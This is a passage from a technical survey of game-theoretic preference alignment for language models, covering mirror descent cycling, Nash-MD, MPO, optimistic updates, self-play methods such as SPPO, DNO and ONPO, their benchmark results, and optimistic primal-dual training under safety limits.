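When the policy mostly answers A, C has the highest win rate. Once C is common, B has the highest win rate, and once B is common, A does again. The policy therefore cycles through the three answers, and its probabilities swing further each time.

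The outward drift follows from the update formula. Each update changes the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy by log Z_t minus η times the equilibrium's win rate against π_t. In this cycle, that win rate is exactly 1/2. The win rate of π_t against itself is also 1/2, so Jensen's inequality gives log Z_t ≥ η/2. The divergence therefore never falls, and for small η it grows by about ½η² times the variance of the win rates.

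The average policy behaves better because a win rate is linear in the opponent's probabilities. At each step, a response's logit changes by η times the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half. After T steps, its win rate against the average policy is therefore 1/2 plus its total logit change divided by ηT. The logits swing back and forth, so the second term shrinks as T grows. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, prove that with η = √(D/T) the average policy's gap is at most 4√(D/T), where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. In the example D is ln 10, so the gap is at most 0.1 after about 3,700 steps.

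Policies can circle even when each one beats the one before it. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that after an exact step, the new policy beats its predecessor with a win rate of at least 1/2 plus the KL divergence of the step divided by η. In the table's run, every policy beats its predecessor, yet the policy at step 20 wins only 38% of comparisons with the policy at step 6.

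Deploying the average of many language models is awkward because it requires storing every policy and picking one at random for each prompt. Twenty copies of a model with 7 billion parameters need about 280 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Merging the parameters into one model gives a different policy. For example, averaging the logits of the 21 policies up to step 20 gives (0.40, 0.43, 0.17), with a gap of 0.089 instead of 0.026. Rosset and colleagues call deploying the mixture unrealistic. Most later work therefore looks for updates whose last policy converges.

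### A penalty towards a reference, fixed or moving

Munos and colleagues penalise both players for their KL divergence from a fixed reference, with strength β, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium, π*_β. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, mixes the current policy with the reference and then improves the mixture against itself:

$$\tilde\pi_t\ \propto\ \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

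They prove that each step satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\|\pi_{t+1})\ \le\ (1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\|\pi_t)+2\eta^2.$$

The first term comes from the pull of the reference policy, and 2η² bounds the outward drift. If η is set to 2/(β(t+2)) at step t, the last policy's divergence after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T+1)).

A smaller β gives an equilibrium with a smaller gap in the original game, but the convergence guarantee then requires more steps. With the starting policy as the reference and β = 0.1, the equilibrium of the penalised game is (0.622, 0.121, 0.257). Its gap in the original game is 0.167, no better than the reference's. With β = 0.01, the equilibrium is (0.351, 0.294, 0.355) and its gap is 0.019, but the number of steps that guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 rises from 80,000 to 8 million.

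Nash-MD's theorem assumes the preference probabilities are known. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Ye and colleagues (2024) analyse the same kind of penalised game, in both online and offline settings, with a preference model learned from a finite class. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduces INPO, which applies ordinary mirror descent to the penalised game, and proves that INPO's last policy also converges at a rate of 1/T.

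*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removes the bias by moving the reference. Its method, MPO, solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Within each penalised game, the KL divergence to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/(1+ηβ) per step if η is at most β/L², where L measures how strongly the win rates respond to changes in the policies. For β = 0.1 and L = 1, cutting the divergence tenfold takes about 231 steps at the largest allowed η. In the cycle with β = 0.1, the KL divergence from the uniform equilibrium starts at 0.324 and falls to 0.217, 0.118 and 0.066 after one, two and three exact solutions.

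The linear rate applies only within each penalised game. For the original game, Wang and colleagues prove convergence as the number of resets grows, but give no rate. Their implementation also departs from the theorem by keeping the opponent fixed between resets. If the policy were optimised exactly against each fixed opponent, it would take a plain mirror descent step with η = 1/β, and repeating such steps makes the policy spiral outward.

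### Optimistic updates

Optimism stabilises the game without a reference. It treats the latest win rates as a forecast of the next ones and steps in advance. Write r_t(y) for the win rate of y against π_t. The optimistic update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[\,2r_t(y)-r_{t-1}(y)\,]\big).$$

The extra term r_t − r_{t−1} extrapolates the latest change in the win rates, so the policy starts to turn before it overshoots. Near the equilibrium of the cycle with η = 2, a plain step increases the policy's distance from equilibrium by 1.8%, while an optimistic step reduces it by 1.9%.

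Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap of the average policy then shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred. Their theorem does not cover the last policy, which their algorithm, ONPO, returns. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) applies optimistic gradient updates to a four-player version of the game that allows for uncertain preferences, and its guarantee is also for the average policy.

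Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last policy converges linearly after an initial period if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability and η times the largest deviation of any preference from 1/2 is below 1/2. The cycle satisfies the first condition, but it would not if we added a fourth response that loses to the other three. A language model can produce very many such responses. The proven rate also depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With 1,000 responses, that cube is at most one in a billion.

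| Method | Equilibrium reached | Policy covered | Steps for error δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mirror descent | Original game | Average | 1/δ² |
| Nash-MD | Penalised game | Last | 1/(β²δ), with δ a KL divergence |
| MPO | Original game, through resets | Last | log(1/δ) for each penalised game |
| ONPO | Original game | Average | 1/δ |
| Optimistic update, Chen and colleagues | Original game | Last | log(1/δ) after an initial period |

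In simulated games with 10 responses and a separate parameter for each, Chen and colleagues observed the linear convergence rate. With a neural policy and 100 responses, the optimistic update did better than the alternatives. SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge in these games, perhaps because each of their updates took only ten gradient steps. Chen and colleagues did not test a language model because they lacked the resources.

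Policies are easy to store and average if the game is small. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples N responses to a prompt from the reference model and solves the game among only those, so each policy is a list of N probabilities. However, the number of comparisons for each prompt grows as N², and the result can be no better than the sampled responses allow.

### Self-play with a language model

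Gokul Swamy and colleagues (2024) pointed out in their work on SPO that because the game is symmetric, one policy can play against itself, so no second model is needed. The remaining task is to fit a network to the mirror descent step, which the regression methods already do for ordinary rewards.

SPPO, by Wu and colleagues (2024), minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t|x)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2\Big],$$

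where P̂ is an estimated win rate. This is the Kimi loss with a win rate as the reward, since a policy's average win rate against itself is exactly 1/2. SPPO therefore has the same implicit penalty on large probability ratios. Estimating win rates is expensive: Zhang and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons for each response.

Using pairs of responses cancels log Z. REBEL extends to cyclic preferences by replacing the difference between two rewards with the difference between two win rates. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) also uses pairs but replaces the squared error with a cross-entropy loss. Assuming that the policy class contains the exact step, Rosset and colleagues bound the squared total variation distance between the fitted policy and the exact step by a concentrability coefficient times a term that shrinks as 1/N for N pairs.

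ONPO avoids estimating win rates. If both responses come from the policy whose win rates the step uses, a single comparison between them is enough. For a plain mirror descent step, the loss is the average of

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_t(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_t(y_l|x)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Each target is crude, but over many pairs a response that wins more often receives more upward pushes, and the average loss has the same minimiser as the regression on exact win rates. ONPO minimises such a loss twice per round, the second time to take the optimistic step.

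The practical version of DNO is further from its theory. In each round, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and a stronger model, the teacher, adds one of its own. An annotator model then compares or scores them. Training applies the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference, to pairs that differ clearly in quality. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as both teacher and annotator, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%.

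### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods on two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The same kind of pairwise preference model chose the winners, and GPT-4 judged the final answers. The table gives the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent:

| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard |
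|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

ONPO has the best score in three of the four columns, but these results support it as a training recipe more than they support its convergence theory. Zhang and colleagues say the scores agree with their faster rate, but the theorem requires η to be at most 1/2, and they tested values from 67 to 200. They also selected the best and worst of eight responses instead of using random pairs, and did not report a duality gap.

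Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently reimplemented the practical version of DNO. They ran three rounds on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and on Mistral 7B Instruct, with GPT-4o as teacher and annotator. These are the length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o:

| Model | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7% | 5.4% |
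| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, GPT-4o as annotator | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| DNO, open-weight annotator | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

SPPO and online DPO ended slightly below the original Llama model, but Tsai and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for these two methods and draw no conclusion from those runs. In separate runs, removing the teacher's responses lowered DNO's score from 43.9% to 37.0%, about the same as offline DPO's. Varying the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. Much of the gain over DPO may therefore come from the teacher's responses.

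GPT-4o also judged the final answers, so some of the measured improvement may come from answers becoming more like GPT-4o's. Mistral's answers grew from an average of 1,375 characters to 7,506. Each setting had a single run, and all the runs date from 2024. Tsai and colleagues did not test cyclic preferences or the average policy that the theorem covers. Their annotator scored every response from 0 to 6. Preference pairs chosen by such scores cannot form a cycle, so this version of DNO in effect trained on a reward.

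### Are cycles common enough to matter?

The argument for these methods rests mainly on older studies of human choice. Zhang and colleagues cite Kenneth May (1954) and Amos Tversky (1969) for evidence of cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues say that researchers have long studied whether individuals have such preferences, and add that a population can have a cycle even if no individual does. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that cycles are very likely under a random model of preferences. None of this shows how often people's comparisons of language model responses form cycles.

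Ordinary training data can hide preference cycles. The InstructGPT labellers ranked several responses at once, and a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. Detecting a cycle across a population would require many people to judge all three pairs among the same three responses.

The strength of a cycle also matters. If each response beat the next with probability only 0.51, no policy would have a gap above 0.02, so choosing any one response would do little harm. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate against every opponent. Plain self-play then converges to it without optimism or averaging.

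Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Ye and colleagues in which a pairwise preference model predicted preferences better than a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. This is only indirect evidence of cycles in the preferences, because a pairwise model takes both responses as input together, which could help it compare them even if there are no cycles.

Self-play can also help by providing a stronger opponent. Against a weak one, most good responses win almost every time, so their win rates hardly differ and provide little guidance. On a summarisation task, Munos and colleagues trained one model only against the initial policy and another against itself. A separate judge model preferred the first model to the initial policy 94% of the time and the self-play model to the initial policy 98% of the time. When the two trained models were compared directly, it preferred the self-play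 model 79% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety. After three rounds of MPO, GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original in 79.5% of comparisons and the original in 9.6%. Without self-play, on the same number of prompts, these figures were 30.1% and 15.7%.

The evidence therefore supports updating the opponent during training, but it does not yet show that the additional machinery for cycles is worthwhile.

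### Safety limits as a second player

A two-player problem also arises with ordinary rewards when training has to satisfy a limit. Suppose the policy should maximise a helpfulness reward r while keeping the average of a safety reward c at or above zero. A multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns the limit into a price:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r+\lambda c\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

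Primal-dual methods update the policy to raise this objective, and raise λ when the policy violates the limit. The policy and λ can then cycle, as the policies in a preference cycle do. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two responses. The first has a helpfulness reward of 1 and a safety reward of −0.7, and the second has 0 and 0.3. The limit then allows the first response a probability of at most 0.3. The reference policy already gives it a probability of 0.3, so the reference policy is optimal, with λ = 1. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, plain updates oscillate without converging, while optimistic updates converge.

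Their method applies optimism to both players, and also handles several rewards and several limits. It first predicts a policy and a multiplier from the previous ones, then uses the predictions to make the actual updates. With L for the objective above, the policy update has the form

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta+\frac{\eta}{1+\eta\beta}\,F^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta L(\pi_\theta,\lambda).$$

This is a natural policy gradient step on the helpfulness reward plus λ times the safety reward, including the KL penalty. For tabular softmax policies, Li and colleagues show that it gives exactly the same policy as mirror descent with both KL penalties.

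With exact updates over all policies, the last policy and multiplier converge linearly to the optimum. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a policy that satisfies every limit with room to spare, and a reference that gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0. Policies with shared parameters are guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of the best policy in the class. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the update errors and on p_min. A language model has so many possible responses that p_min is practically zero, so the bound is unlikely to be informative.

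Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 prompts, with step sizes large enough to destabilise the plain method. The optimistic version scored higher on both helpfulness and safety by the end. In this experiment, the policy updates were ordinary PPO steps, and only the multiplier used optimism. The scores came from reward and safety models, so a policy that satisfies the limit on average could still give unsafe answers that the safety model scores incorrectly.
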